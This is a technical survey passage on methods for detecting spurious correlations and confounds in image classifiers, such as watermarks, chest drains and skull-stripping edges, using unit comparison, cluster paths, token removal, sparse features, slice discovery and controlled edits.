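An analyst can also compare the units of a network with each other instead of grouping images. In *DORA*, Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) look for outliers among these units. This approach suits the search for artefacts, because a unit that responds to printed characters should have little in common with units that respond to fur, wheels or leaves. One way to compare two units is to take the images that activate each one most and check how strongly the other responds.

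This approach works only when such units are rare. In a network like GoogLeNet, where Chinese watermarks affected up to 285 class scores, the sensitive units would form their own group, and a search for isolated units could miss them.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes a way to search a model's neurons by meaning. The method uses a second model, trained on several kinds of data such as images and text, to turn every neuron into a vector. The vectors form a searchable database that links to the relevant training images. An auditor can search it for "watermark" without first collecting watermarked images, and can compare the concepts that two models have learned.

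A text search, like a test for a named concept, depends on someone thinking of the right word. Clustering the vectors avoids this, but if the second model has no clear representation of an unusual scanner mark, it would probably give the neuron that responds to the mark an uninformative vector.

### Paths through several layers

*Cluster Paths* (Kroeger and Bindschaedler, 2025) runs k-means separately on the activations of several layers, which avoids having to choose a single layer. It then describes each image by its sequence of cluster numbers, called a path. For example, an image in cluster 2 of the first layer, cluster 5 of the second and cluster 1 of the third has the path 2→5→1.

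The researchers tested a planted confound on two CIFAR-10 classes, cats and dogs. Each cat picture had a 90% chance of getting a red patch, and each dog picture had a 90% chance of getting a blue one. A small network trained on these pictures reached 96.5% accuracy on similar test pictures but only 54% when the patch colours were random, so it had learned little except the patch. The researchers then clustered the network's activations at four layers for 10,000 pictures, and nearly all the pictures followed three of the 24 possible paths through the clusters.

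| Path | Pictures | Cats | Dogs | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0→1→1→1 | 4,578 | 52 | 4,526 | Blue on 4,576 |
| 1→0→0→0 | 4,572 | 4,531 | 41 | Red on 4,567 |
| 1→0→0→2 | 847 | 416 | 431 | Mixed colours |

The split between the first two paths is not suspicious in itself, because a sound classifier would also separate most cats from most dogs. The 52 cats on the dogs' path are stronger evidence of a confound, since at least 50 of them had a blue patch. The random-colour test then confirmed that the network depended on the patch.

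This confound was much easier to find than the grey patch on the aeroplanes. It appeared in most pictures in both classes and was almost the only feature the network used, so it dominated the activations. The result does not show that cluster paths would find a watermark that appears in only a fifth of one class's pictures.

Kroeger and Bindschaedler also trained a network to recognise five kinds of hair in photographs of celebrities. To measure how much of the network's behaviour the paths capture, they trained a simple model to predict its answers from the paths alone. The simple model agreed with the network on 81% of the pictures when the last layer had five clusters, and on about 90% when it had fifteen.

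Some of the paths suggested confounds. One path for grey hair contained mostly images of men in formal suits. A path for blond hair had warm, earth-coloured backgrounds and included several people with brown hair whom the network had labeled blond. The researchers inferred the role of clothing and background by looking at the pictures. A test that changed only the background would be stronger evidence.

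In a test with the same network, the researchers shifted the faces by up to 5% of the picture's size. About a fifth of the cluster assignments changed, while accuracy was still 91%. Hidden-layer activations are therefore sensitive to position, though less so than pixel maps should be.

The ImageNet experiment used a vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into patches and passes information between them. Clustering the activations at four of its layers into 20, 20, 20 and 100 groups allows 800,000 paths, of which 28,712 occurred. The 1,000 most common covered 47% of the pictures, which a reviewer could inspect as 1,000 groups. A language model suggested names for the differences between paths, such as "solid blue backgrounds". The experiment shows that the method can run on a model with 1,000 classes, but it included no planted confound, so it does not measure how many real confounds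 the paths reveal.

### Removing one patch at a time

Vision transformers also allow a more direct measure of influence. A common version divides a 224×224 picture into 196 patches and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that the network processes. Unlike a convolutional network, it can run with some tokens missing. This avoids painting over part of the picture with grey or black, which can itself change the prediction.

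In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) measure each token's influence by removing that token alone and recording how much the model's confidence in the correct class falls. They then compute two indices that compare influence outside and inside the box that ImageNet's annotators drew around the object. The first divides the average influence outside the box by the average inside, and the second divides the largest influence outside by the largest inside. A value above 1 means that the surroundings mattered more than the object.

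The second index detects small marks better. Suppose the 46 tokens in the box have an average influence of 0.01 and a maximum of 0.05. Outside the box, two tokens on a watermark have an influence of 0.20 each and the other 148 have none. The average index is about 0.27, which looks harmless, while the maximum index is 4.

The team applied both indices to the ImageNet validation set, which has about 50,000 pictures in 1,000 classes. They left out 11,221 pictures in which the box covered nearly the whole picture. They compared three transformers with the same design but different training. One was trained on labels, and the other two, DINO and MAE, were first trained on pictures alone. On pictures that all three models classified correctly, the maximum index averaged 0.64 for the label-trained model, 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for MAE. The same three classes had the highest averages in every model.

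| Class | Trained on labels | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space bar | 4.99 | 3.69 | 2.56 |
| Puck | 3.84 | 3.26 | 3.09 |
| Ping-pong ball | 3.35 | 4.83 | 3.18 |

These values do not necessarily indicate confounds. A ping-pong ball may fill a single token, and the table and players around it are reasonable evidence of what it is. Pictures of space bars are nearly identical to those in the typewriter keyboard class. Kang and colleagues examined several hundred pictures with high values and traced many of the values to tiny objects, inconsistent boxes, similar classes or people who often appear with the object. They also found pictures whose most influential tokens lay on a watermark.

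The team acknowledge that they did not check the indices against known confounds. Their comparison with Grad-CAM is encouraging, but it favours their method because they selected the most influential token by how much its removal lowers confidence. In the model trained on labels, removing that token lowered confidence by 0.06 on average, compared with 0.02 for the token that Grad-CAM rated highest.

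The indices could miss two kinds of confound. A watermark printed across the object lies inside the box, so it counts as part of the object. A watermark that covers several tokens may have little measured influence, because removing one token leaves enough of the watermark to support the prediction. The method needs boxes, so it suits datasets that already have them. Without boxes, an analyst could still cluster the influence maps in the same way as relevance maps.

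### Sparse features and concept circuits

A single channel often responds to several unrelated things, which makes both clustering and naming harder. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small network that takes a layer's activations $x$, computes a longer list of features $z$, and reconstructs the activations from that list:

$$z = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}\,x) \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z$$

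A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct its input accurately, with a penalty for using many features at once, so only a few are active for any input. An analyst can then list the features that are active in a class and view the images that activate each one most strongly.

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, compared sparse autoencoder features with those of a cross-layer transcoder, a related network that reproduces the computation between layers instead of one layer's activations. They tested both on photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, in which the background usually matches the bird. A classifier built on CLIP recognised 48% of waterbirds on land. Switching off the sparse autoencoder's background features raised this to 53%, and doing the same with a newer variant of the autoencoder raised it to 56%. With the transcoder's features it rose to 71%,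 while accuracy for landbirds on land fell from 98% to 95%. The researchers chose these features by separating the training pictures by background, so the test measures how well the features isolate a known confound, not whether they reveal an unknown one.

To look for unknown confounds, Chen and colleagues read the connections between features directly from the transcoder's weights. A feature $s$ in one layer has a weight $w_{s \to t}$ on a feature $t$ in a later layer. Weights can be large even between features that are rarely active together, which the researchers call interference, so they multiply each weight by the share of inputs in which both features are active. A weight of 2 between features that are active together in 5% of inputs becomes 0.1, and a weight of 0.3 between features that are active together in 60% of inputs becomes 0.18. The resulting network of features is a concept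 circuit.

They checked these circuits on 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. For each class, they replaced ten features with their average values and measured accuracy.

| Features replaced | CLIP | DINO | Trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 76% | 70% |
| Random | 66% | 73% | 66% |
| Most often active together | 50% | 72% | 62% |
| Largest original weight | 48% | 67% | 60% |
| Largest adjusted weight | 22% | 62% | 44% |

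The adjusted weights picked out the most important features in all three models. The effect was clearest in CLIP and smallest in DINO, where accuracy fell by 14 points.

Chen and colleagues flag confounds in a separate step. They take the feature that most influences a class score and look at the earlier features connected to it. They flag an earlier feature as spurious if it has a high weight but the two are seldom active together in pictures of the class. If the weight is high and the two are often active together, they call the earlier feature causal. They combine pictures from ImageNet and two other collections to keep the peculiarities of one dataset from distorting these frequencies.

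They demonstrated the rule on two classes, flagging graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds. Both match confounds that earlier researchers had found in ImageNet. The 50-class experiment supports the circuits but does not show how often the rule is right.

The rule should catch a watermark that appears on a fifth of the horse pictures, because it is influential but absent from most of the class. It would probably miss the water below boats, classifying it as causal because it is influential and nearly always present. It could also wrongly flag a real part of an object as a confound if that part is rarely visible, such as the underside of an aeroplane. Interference also causes false alarms, because it produces high weights between features that rarely occur together.

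SpRAy searched for spurious correlations in 2019 without being told which ones to look for, although Chen and colleagues describe their later method as, to their knowledge, the first that aims to uncover them without domain knowledge. Their rule automates more of the selection than SpRAy because it flags individual features instead of leaving a person to find what the images in a cluster have in common. Someone still has to look at the images associated with a flagged feature to recognise it as graffiti.

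## Finding groups through the model's errors

A classifier that relies on a tag is likely to fail when the tag is missing or appears on a picture of something else. Slice discovery uses these failures to find slices, which are groups of images that are close together in an embedding and on which the model makes the same kind of mistake.

Clustering relevance maps puts the watermarked horses together. A slice would instead contain horses without the watermark, or cars with it, so a reviewer may have to notice that the watermark is missing. In chest X-rays, models that detect a collapsed lung often rely on the drain that doctors insert to treat it. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the two resulting slices: collapsed lungs without a drain, and normal X-rays with one. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) points out that the patients without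 a drain are the clinically important ones, since the drain is the usual treatment.

Unlike LRP, slice discovery needs correct labels, because an algorithm can't count a model's errors without them. Wrong labels also produce slices. In *The Spotlight*, d'Eon and colleagues (2021) looked at the product reviews on which a language model had the highest loss, a measure of how wrong a prediction is. Almost all of these reviews were mislabeled, such as complaints with four or five stars.

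The method also needs counterexamples, which are images in which the confound is absent or misleading.

### Fifty pictures without the tag

Suppose a held-out set has 1,000 horse pictures, and 950 of them have a tag that the model relies on.

| Pictures | Number | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged | 950 | 19 | 2% |
| Untagged | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 49 | 4.9% |

The untagged pictures make up 5% of the set but account for 61% of the errors. If the embedding encodes the tag, the untagged pictures lie close together, and the algorithm finds a group of 50 pictures with an error rate twelve times the average.

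Now suppose that all 1,000 held-out pictures have the tag. The model makes about 20 errors, scattered among ordinary horses, and its accuracy rises to 98%. It would still fail on 60% of untagged horses, but no embedding or clustering algorithm can reveal this because the held-out data contain no untagged horses. The relevance maps would still highlight the tag, but it would not separate any cluster from the rest, because every picture has it.

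Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, argue that held-out sets rarely contain the counterexamples this approach needs, except in benchmarks built to include them. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so a feature missing from 5% of a class would be missing from two or three of them. Training sets are larger, but a network may have memorised the exceptions and make no errors on them.

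### How Domino finds a slice

Domino, the method of Eyuboglu and colleagues, first computes an embedding of each held-out image with a model trained on images and text together, such as CLIP. For long embeddings, it keeps the 128 directions along which the images vary most. It then fits a Gaussian mixture that covers labels and predictions as well as embeddings. Each group $j$ has a share of the data, a cloud of embeddings, a distribution of correct labels and a distribution of predictions. For image $i$ with embedding $z_i$, label $y_i$ and prediction $\hat y_i$, the fit maximises

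$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{j} P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

Here $P(S_j)$ is the share of images in group $j$. The other three factors measure how typical the image's embedding, label and prediction are of that group. The algorithm estimates how likely each image is to belong to each group, then updates the groups to fit those estimates, and repeats both steps until the result settles.

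The exponent $\gamma$ sets how much labels and predictions count relative to the embedding. Without it, one label and one prediction would have little influence compared with the embedding's 128 numbers. Eyuboglu and colleagues set it to 10. They advise lowering it if the slices seem incoherent and raising it if the model does not do badly on them.

The two groups in the table, with error rates of 2% and 60%, show how strong this setting is. All the pictures are horses, so the label factor is the same for both groups. A misclassified picture is 30 times as probable in the second group, and raising 30 to the tenth power gives about 590 trillion. A correctly classified picture is 2.45 times as probable in the first group, which becomes a factor of about 7,800 when raised to the same power. The 20 untagged horses that the model classified correctly may therefore be grouped with the tagged ones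 unless their embeddings are different enough to prevent it. The slice would then make it look as if the model always fails on untagged horses, when it fails on 60% of them.

Domino starts each group from one type of outcome, such as horses that the model missed, so that different kinds of mistake don't mix. It fits 25 groups and ranks them by the difference between their labels and predictions:

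$$\sum_{c}\left|\hat p_c-p_c\right|$$

where $p_c$ is the share of the group with label $c$ and $\hat p_c$ the share that the model assigned to it. The untagged group has 100% horse labels and 40% horse predictions, so it scores 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, against 0.04 for the tagged group. A group with ten missed horses and ten cars mistaken for horses would score zero, because the errors cancel, which is a further reason to keep types of mistake apart. Finally, Domino suggests a phrase that describes each slice.

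### GEORGE, Spotlight and PlaneSpot

Other methods differ mainly in when they take the errors into account.

| Method | Embedding | Role of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| GEORGE | The model's own last hidden layer | Mostly checked after clustering |
| Spotlight | The model's own last hidden layer | Define the one region to search for |
| PlaneSpot | The same, reduced to two dimensions | Enter as the model's confidence |
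| Domino | A separate model of images and text | Enter as labels and predictions |

GEORGE, from Sohoni and colleagues, divides each class into clusters and then measures the model's accuracy on each. It found a real artefact in a public collection of skin photographs, in which 48% of the benign lesions have a brightly coloured patch beside them. Benign pictures without the patch sometimes fell into several clusters, which together contained more than 97% of such pictures and almost nothing else. The model's AUC for separating malignant from benign lesions was 0.957 overall and 0.922 without the patched pictures. In 70% of runs, one cluster consisted mainly of benign lesions that had needed a biopsy to diagnose, and the AUC for this kind of lesion was 0.875.

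Spotlight does not divide up the whole dataset. It looks for a centre $\mu$ and a width, set by $\tau$, that maximise the average loss inside a single region:

$$\max_{\mu,\tau}\ \frac{\sum_i k_i \ell_i}{\sum_i k_i}\quad\text{with}\quad \sum_i k_i \ge S,\qquad k_i=\max\left(1-\tau\lVert x_i-\mu\rVert^2,\,0\right)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on image $i$, $x_i$ its embedding, and $S$ a minimum size that stops the region from shrinking to a few outliers. d'Eon and colleagues settled on 2% of the data for images, which would be 20 of the 1,000 horses. A minimum of 10% would force the region to include at least 50 tagged pictures and roughly halve its error rate. Spotlight finds further regions by reducing the loss of the images it has already covered and searching again. A region can span several classes, so it could include both untagged horses and tagged cars.

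*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduces PlaneSpot, which compresses the embeddings of a class to two dimensions, adds the model's confidence as a third, and clusters the result. PlaneSpot ranks clusters by error rate times number of errors, which gives 0.6 × 30 = 18 for the untagged horses and 0.02 × 19 = 0.38 for the rest.

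None of these methods can distinguish a confound from ordinary difficulty. When d'Eon and colleagues ran Spotlight on a model that predicts gender from faces, it returned faces in profile, young children and faces in shadow. These findings are useful, but they reveal hard cases rather than a feature the model wrongly relies on.

### Benchmarks with known slices

Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases, mostly from photographs and chest X-rays, with 30 from recordings of brain activity. Each pairs a trained model with a known slice on which the model's accuracy is at least 10 points lower. Domino identified 36% of the slices, 12 points more than earlier methods.

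The benchmark includes 706 cases classed as correlations between the label and another feature, the type closest to a confound. For the cases of this type in photographs, sorting images by label and prediction worked better than Domino's mixture model. This much simpler method puts all the missed horses in one group and all the false alarms in another. Eyuboglu and colleagues conclude that it may be enough when the correlation is strong. In the horse example, ten errors drawn at random would include about six untagged pictures, so a reviewer could notice the pattern without clustering. Domino was better at finding rare subtypes and groups with many wrong labels.

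Across all types of slice in photographs, CLIP's embeddings beat the classifier's own activations by nearly 15 points on average, measured by the share of a slice's top ten images that belonged to the known group. The gap was much smaller for correlations, as one would expect if a model that relies on a feature also represents it.

Plumb and colleagues compared four methods on synthetic images of simple shapes and on photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The fourth, Barlow, uses a decision tree. The researchers gave each model up to three weaknesses and counted a weakness as found if the method's groups covered most of it without including many other images. They set both thresholds at 80% for the synthetic images and 50% for the photographs.

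| Method | Found in synthetic images | Found in photographs |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |

Every method did far worse on photographs, even with the easier thresholds. The methods also tended to find a smaller share of a model's weaknesses when it had more of them, often because they merged two weaknesses into one group. Narrow weaknesses, such as elephants with people, were harder to find than broad ones, such as zebras.

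The experimenters created these weaknesses by mislabeling some training images. The models therefore failed because they had learned wrong answers, not because a tag was missing, so the table is better evidence about grouping errors in general than about finding confounds.

### Do people draw the right conclusions?

A slice is only useful if somebody can work out what its images share. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested this with 15 computer science students and a model that detects objects in COCO photographs, without planting any weaknesses. Each student saw 12 groups of 20 images, from Domino, PlaneSpot or a random selection of the model's errors, and described where they thought the model did badly.

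To check a description, the researchers collected other pictures that matched it and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted the description as correct if accuracy was more than 20 points lower than on pictures of the object in general. They found enough pictures to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the images | Correct descriptions | Images matching the description, out of 20 |
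|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Groups from both methods had significantly more matching images than the random errors, but only Domino's led to significantly more correct descriptions. PlaneSpot's groups looked just as coherent as Domino's but led to fewer correct descriptions, and Johnson and colleagues found no significant association between coherence and correctness across both methods. When at least 15 of a group's 20 images matched, 60% of the descriptions were correct, almost the same as the 61% for all groups from the two methods.

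The likely cause is that the algorithms select for errors. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises 90% of zebras photographed with people. If a method returns only the other 10%, the images form a coherent group but wrongly suggest that the model fails on all such pictures. It is therefore essential to check new images that fit the group's description, including ones that the model gets right.

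The students also disagreed with each other. Three of them saw each slice. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the slices, and for 30% they gave three different ones. Having several people describe a slice independently takes little work and gives more candidate descriptions to test.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has moved towards real failures, where nobody knows the right answer in advance. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) applied a simplified form of slice discovery to a model that detects an enlarged heart, using 223,228 chest X-rays. They compared 15 discovered groups with 17 defined by recorded information such as age, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam. The model's accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the discovered groups and from 80% to 94% across the groups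 defined by recorded information.

One group accounts for most of the difference. The clustering used the model's predictions, and nearly all the predictions in this group were positive. Such a group will necessarily have very few missed cases and very many false alarms, whatever else its images share. Without it, the discovered groups range from 76% to 92%, a spread of 16 points, compared with 14 for the recorded groups.

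The groups were still informative. One with 76% accuracy was associated with pacemakers, although only 200 test images were annotated for them. A pacemaker is a plausible confound for an enlarged heart, but the association doesn't show that the model relied on pacemakers. Other groups remained unexplained. In two of them, both associated with support devices such as tubes, the model detected enlarged hearts at rates 24 percentage points apart, and nothing in the records explained the difference.

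Other researchers are changing what the algorithms group and how the results are scored. *CB-SLICE* (2026) groups errors by named concepts instead of a general embedding, so each slice comes with an explanation, but it requires a classifier that bases its predictions on such concepts. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) proposes a measure of coherence that needs no known slices. That helps on real data, but Johnson and colleagues' results give reason not to treat coherence as success. *GH-ESD* (2025) criticises existing benchmarks for relying on artificial correlations and offers a set of real failures identified by experts. The set covers only models that locate or outline objects, so classifiers still lack an equivalent.

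### When to use errors, relevance maps or both

Errors are the better starting point when a confound appears in most of a class and the held-out set includes exceptions. Relevance maps for most of the class then look similar, but the model makes noticeably more errors on the exceptions. Errors are also useful when an analyst can only query the model, since Domino needs its predictions but not its activations or gradients. The simplest check, looking through the missed images and false alarms for each class, should come first.

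Relevance maps are preferable when labels are unreliable, the model makes few errors, or the held-out images come from the same source as the training images. They are also better for finding a confound that appears in a minority of a class. In the earlier example of a tag on 20% of a class, accuracy on the untagged pictures was 90%, close to the overall 91.6%, so the untagged pictures would hardly form a slice. The serious weakness is the model's reliance on the tag in the tagged pictures, where it makes almost no errors as long as the tag is there.

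If counterexamples are missing, the best remedy is to add labeled images from another hospital, camera or website. This doesn't require knowing the confound, though the new images may differ in other ways that also cause errors. Păduraru and colleagues avoid the need for counterexamples by examining a classifier's weights. They start the weights for each class at CLIP's embedding of the class name, train the classifier, and look for unrelated concepts that the weights have come to resemble. For "fire truck", one such concept was firemen. The classifier recognized the peafowl in all 1,000 generated pictures of peafowl alone. When the generated pictures also included firemen, it recognized the peafowl in only 5.3% and labeled 93.4% "fire truck". The concepts come from automatic captions, so the method would probably miss a scanner mark that the captions don't mention.

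When labels and varied held-out images are available, it makes sense to search both the relevance maps and the model's errors for groups. A cluster of maps that highlight a corner, together with a group of misclassified images in which that corner is empty, is much stronger evidence of a confound than either alone. If only the maps form a group, the held-out set may lack counterexamples, or the model may not depend on the feature. If only the errors form a group, the cause may be wrong labels or difficult images, and the reviewer should check for those before suspecting a confound.

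## Testing whether a cluster shares a confound

A clustering algorithm groups similar images, so a reviewer who looks for a shared feature in a candidate cluster will almost always find one. Inspection can show whether that feature is a plausible confound, but only an experiment can show that the model's predictions depend on it.

### Inspecting a cluster

A reviewer can start by comparing about 20 members of the cluster with 20 non-members from the same class, side by side, each next to its relevance map. Some of the members should be drawn at random, because the images nearest the cluster's centre make it look more uniform than it is. All the maps need the same colour scale. The images should appear as the network receives them, after any padding and cropping, since those steps can create artefacts. The display should also include file names, dates and sources, because a reviewer can sometimes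 explain a group faster from these than from the pixels.

The next step is to write down a hypothesis that could turn out to be false. For example, "White text at the bottom left raises the score for 'horse'" specifies a feature, a place, a class and a direction, and a second person could sort images by it. "The model uses the background" would be too vague. Writing the hypothesis down also stops the reviewer from adjusting the description to fit each new image.

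The reviewer then checks the hypothesis on images outside the cluster. Suppose someone who doesn't know which images are members marks every picture that contains the text:

| Pictures | Number | With the text | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horses in the cluster | 150 | 140 | 93% |
| Other horses | 850 | 60 | 7% |
| Other classes | 9,000 | 9 | 0.1% |

The text appears in 20% of all horse images and almost no others, so it correlates with the label. The 60 horse images that have the text but fall outside the cluster are the most informative. The algorithm may have left them out because the text is in a different position, but if the model relies on the text, their maps should still highlight it. If they don't, something other than the text probably explains the cluster.

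### Tight clusters with harmless causes

When a cluster doesn't share a confound, the most common explanation is near-duplicates, such as photographs taken in a burst, frames from one video or repeated scans of one patient. In a brain-scan dataset with six scans per patient, a very tight group of maps may all come from one patient. Repeating the clustering with only one image per person or scene shows whether the group remains.

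A tight cluster can also come from a shared pose, such as horses photographed from the front in mid-jump, or from a legitimate subtype, such as Dalmatians within the class "dog" or a rare form of a disease with its own appearance. In these cases the relevance lies on the object itself, and it may take a specialist to recognise a subtype. Anders and colleagues note that whether a feature counts as a Clever Hans artefact often depends on expert knowledge and on what people expect of the model.

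One useful test is whether the feature would still go with the label if someone else had collected the images. Dalmatians would still have spots, but another collector's horse photographs would lack the copyright text. The test works for artefacts but doesn't settle cases like the water behind waterbirds, where the answer depends on what the classifier is for.

### Naming the shared feature automatically

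Software can suggest what the images in a cluster have in common. *SPELUNKA* (2026) describes a pipeline that captions every image, extracts objects, descriptions and settings from the captions, and merges different words for the same thing, such as "television" and "TVs". This gives each image a set of yes-or-no labels without anyone having to define them in advance. *SPELUNKA* uses the labels to look for spurious associations in vision-language models, which process images and text together. A reviewer could also use them to compare a cluster with the rest of its class.

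Some systems also generate an explanation of a cluster's errors, which needs more caution than the cluster's name. *VISLIX* (2025) shows a group of waterbird images on which a classifier was 58% accurate. Anyone can check the generated description, "Ducks depicted in various non-water environments", by looking at the images. The accompanying explanation attributes the errors to sky and forest backgrounds, but the images alone cannot confirm that cause.

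Vision-language models also report features that are not there. *GH-ESD* guards against this with a statistical test. A language model proposes conditions under which an object detector might fail, such as "bicycle at night", and a vision-language model rates how well each object fits. The rating comes from the model's internal scores for the answers "yes" and "no":

$$c = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

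Scores of 2 and 0 give a rating of 0.88. The method keeps a condition only if the detector's errors become more frequent as the rating rises. It tests this with the steepest slope in any window of the sorted ratings, which can be large by chance because there are many windows. The same paper also offers a test that is easier to defend, a rank correlation of at least 0.5 with p below 0.05. On failures that experts had defined, 73% of the ten best matches were correct, against 63% for the baseline, so about a quarter of the images grouped under a name don't belong there.

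An agent can also run its own experiments. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built one called SAIA on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. SAIA proposes an attribute that a model may rely on, generates or edits images to test it, and reads the tested model's scores. Once SAIA reaches a conclusion, a separate copy of the language model writes prompts for new images with and without the attribute. If the two sets don't get clearly different scores, SAIA revises its hypothesis and tests again. In one case it first concluded that a model recognised teddy bears by educational settings, then found that the highest scores went to pictures of a child interacting with the toy.

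The researchers tested SAIA on 130 models with planted reliances. A second language model compared its descriptions with those of three simpler methods and preferred SAIA's about 60% of the time when the reliance was strong. Chance would be 50%. They also built ten models that depended on two attributes:

| Planted rule | SAIA found both attributes | Agent without the self-check |
|---|---|---|
| Both attributes needed | 80% | 0% |
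| Either attribute enough | 20% | 0% |

Li and colleagues think SAIA probably stops once it finds one sufficient attribute. A human reviewer can make the same mistake by ending the review of a class after confirming the first watermark.

SAIA's other errors came from its tools. Image generators draw rare objects poorly, and the language model's biases affect what it proposes. SAIA did worse on models that relied on unexpected attributes, such as an apron detector that gave higher scores to aprons worn by men. The benchmark was also fairly easy. Its planted attributes were simple to name, whereas a faint scanner mark would be much harder to describe in a prompt. The researchers planted each attribute by lowering an object detector's score whenever a second detector did not find the attribute, so none of the models had learned its reliance from confounded data.

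### Measuring the effect of an edit

The most direct test of influence is to change the feature and keep everything else the same. If $f(x_i)$ is the model's score for image $i$ and $x_i'$ is the edited image, the mean change over $n$ images is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[f(x_i)-f(x_i')\right]$$

A drop might come from the editing and not from the loss of the feature, because any retouched patch can disturb a network. The test therefore needs a control edit of the same size elsewhere in the image. The control should cover a similarly plain area, since painting over the horse's head would lower the score for good reason. Here are the probabilities of "horse" for five tagged pictures:

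| Picture | Original | Tag removed | Control edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.87 |

Removing the tag lowers the mean by 0.40 and the control edit lowers it by 0.03, so the tag accounts for about 0.37. With only five pictures, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.61. Fifty pictures with the same spread would narrow it to about 0.06 either side of the mean. Picture 4 hardly changed, perhaps because the horse in it is easy to recognise.

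An effect can be hard to see when probabilities are near 1. A fall from 0.999 to 0.99 looks negligible, but it cuts the odds by a factor of about ten, so the change in the raw score is worth computing too.

Adding the feature to pictures of other classes tests whether it can produce the label by itself. For a watermark, a good control is a mark of the same size and colour with different text. If both marks raise the score for "horse" equally, the model responds to any text in that corner. Adding and removing a feature can give conflicting results, as they did for the rounded corners in the "stole" class. Removal can also miss a real confound when the images contain a second cue from the same source. If one website adds both a watermark and a grey border, the model can still use one when the other is removed, so the experiment should include a version with both removed.

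When the analyst suspects that a preprocessing step introduced the confound, they can run the same photographs through a different version of that step, as in the padding test on aeroplanes.

Some features are hard to edit in pixels, such as blur or the apparent age of a patient. Here the analyst can shift the network's activations instead, along the direction $v$ that a concept test finds for the feature, scaled to length 1. For an image with activations $h$, the shifted version is

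$$h' = h-(v\cdot h-m)\,v$$

where $m$ is the average of $v\cdot h$ over images without the feature. If a tagged image has $v\cdot h=5$ and $m=1$, the shift subtracts four units along $v$, and the remaining layers compute a new score. A shift of the same length in a random direction serves as the control. The method depends on well-matched example sets. If the tagged pictures are mostly outdoor portraits, the direction will partly represent outdoor portraits.

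Counterfactual explainers instead search for a small change that flips the model's decision, and the reviewer looks at what changed. In an example from Delzer and Bender, the explainer flipped a smile classifier trained on watermarked faces from "not smiling" to "smiling" by making the watermark bolder, without changing the mouth. Such edits are hard to interpret if several attributes change together. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes a method that changes one attribute at a time and demonstrates it on a classifier for blond hair.

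### Skull-stripping in Alzheimer's classification

Software for brain scans often removes everything outside the brain before the image reaches a classifier. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025), Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues asked whether this step itself introduces a cue that the classifier can use.

They used 990 scans from 159 Alzheimer's patients and 990 from 201 healthy people, matched by age and sex, and kept each person's scans in the same part of the data split. They prepared the scans in eight ways, with or without the skull and in the original grey values or in black and white. The black-and-white versions remove the texture of grey and white matter and keep mainly shape. The threshold for converting to black and white, a percentage of the typical brightness of white matter, determines how much tissue stays visible.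 For each version, they trained a small network up to 30 times with different data splits and starting weights.

| Image | Whole head | Brain only |
|---|---|---|
| Original grey values | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Black and white, 13.75% threshold | about 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Black and white, 27.5% threshold | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Black and white, 41.25% threshold | 78.0% | 81.6% |

Skull-stripping raised accuracy by 10.5 points, and then removing the texture lowered it by at most 3.5 points. For each black-and-white version of the stripped scans, fewer than 10% of the statistical comparisons with the grey version showed a significant difference. These results show that a network can reach nearly the same accuracy from shape, although each test set had only about 300 scans, so the comparisons could have missed small differences. In the LRP maps for the stripped scans, relevance lay mostly along the edge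 of the brain.

The team also ran SpRAy on both the scans and the maps, after reducing them to 2 mm resolution. Of the three models they discuss in detail, only the one trained on whole heads at the 41.25% threshold had map clusters that matched the diagnosis. One of its clusters had relevance in the skull, where signs of Alzheimer's disease would be unexpected. The healthy people whom the stripped-scan model misclassified fell into two clusters, one with more relevance on the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain. The main finding came from the retraining and the average maps rather than the clustering, which is unsurprising because all the stripped scans share the artificial edge.

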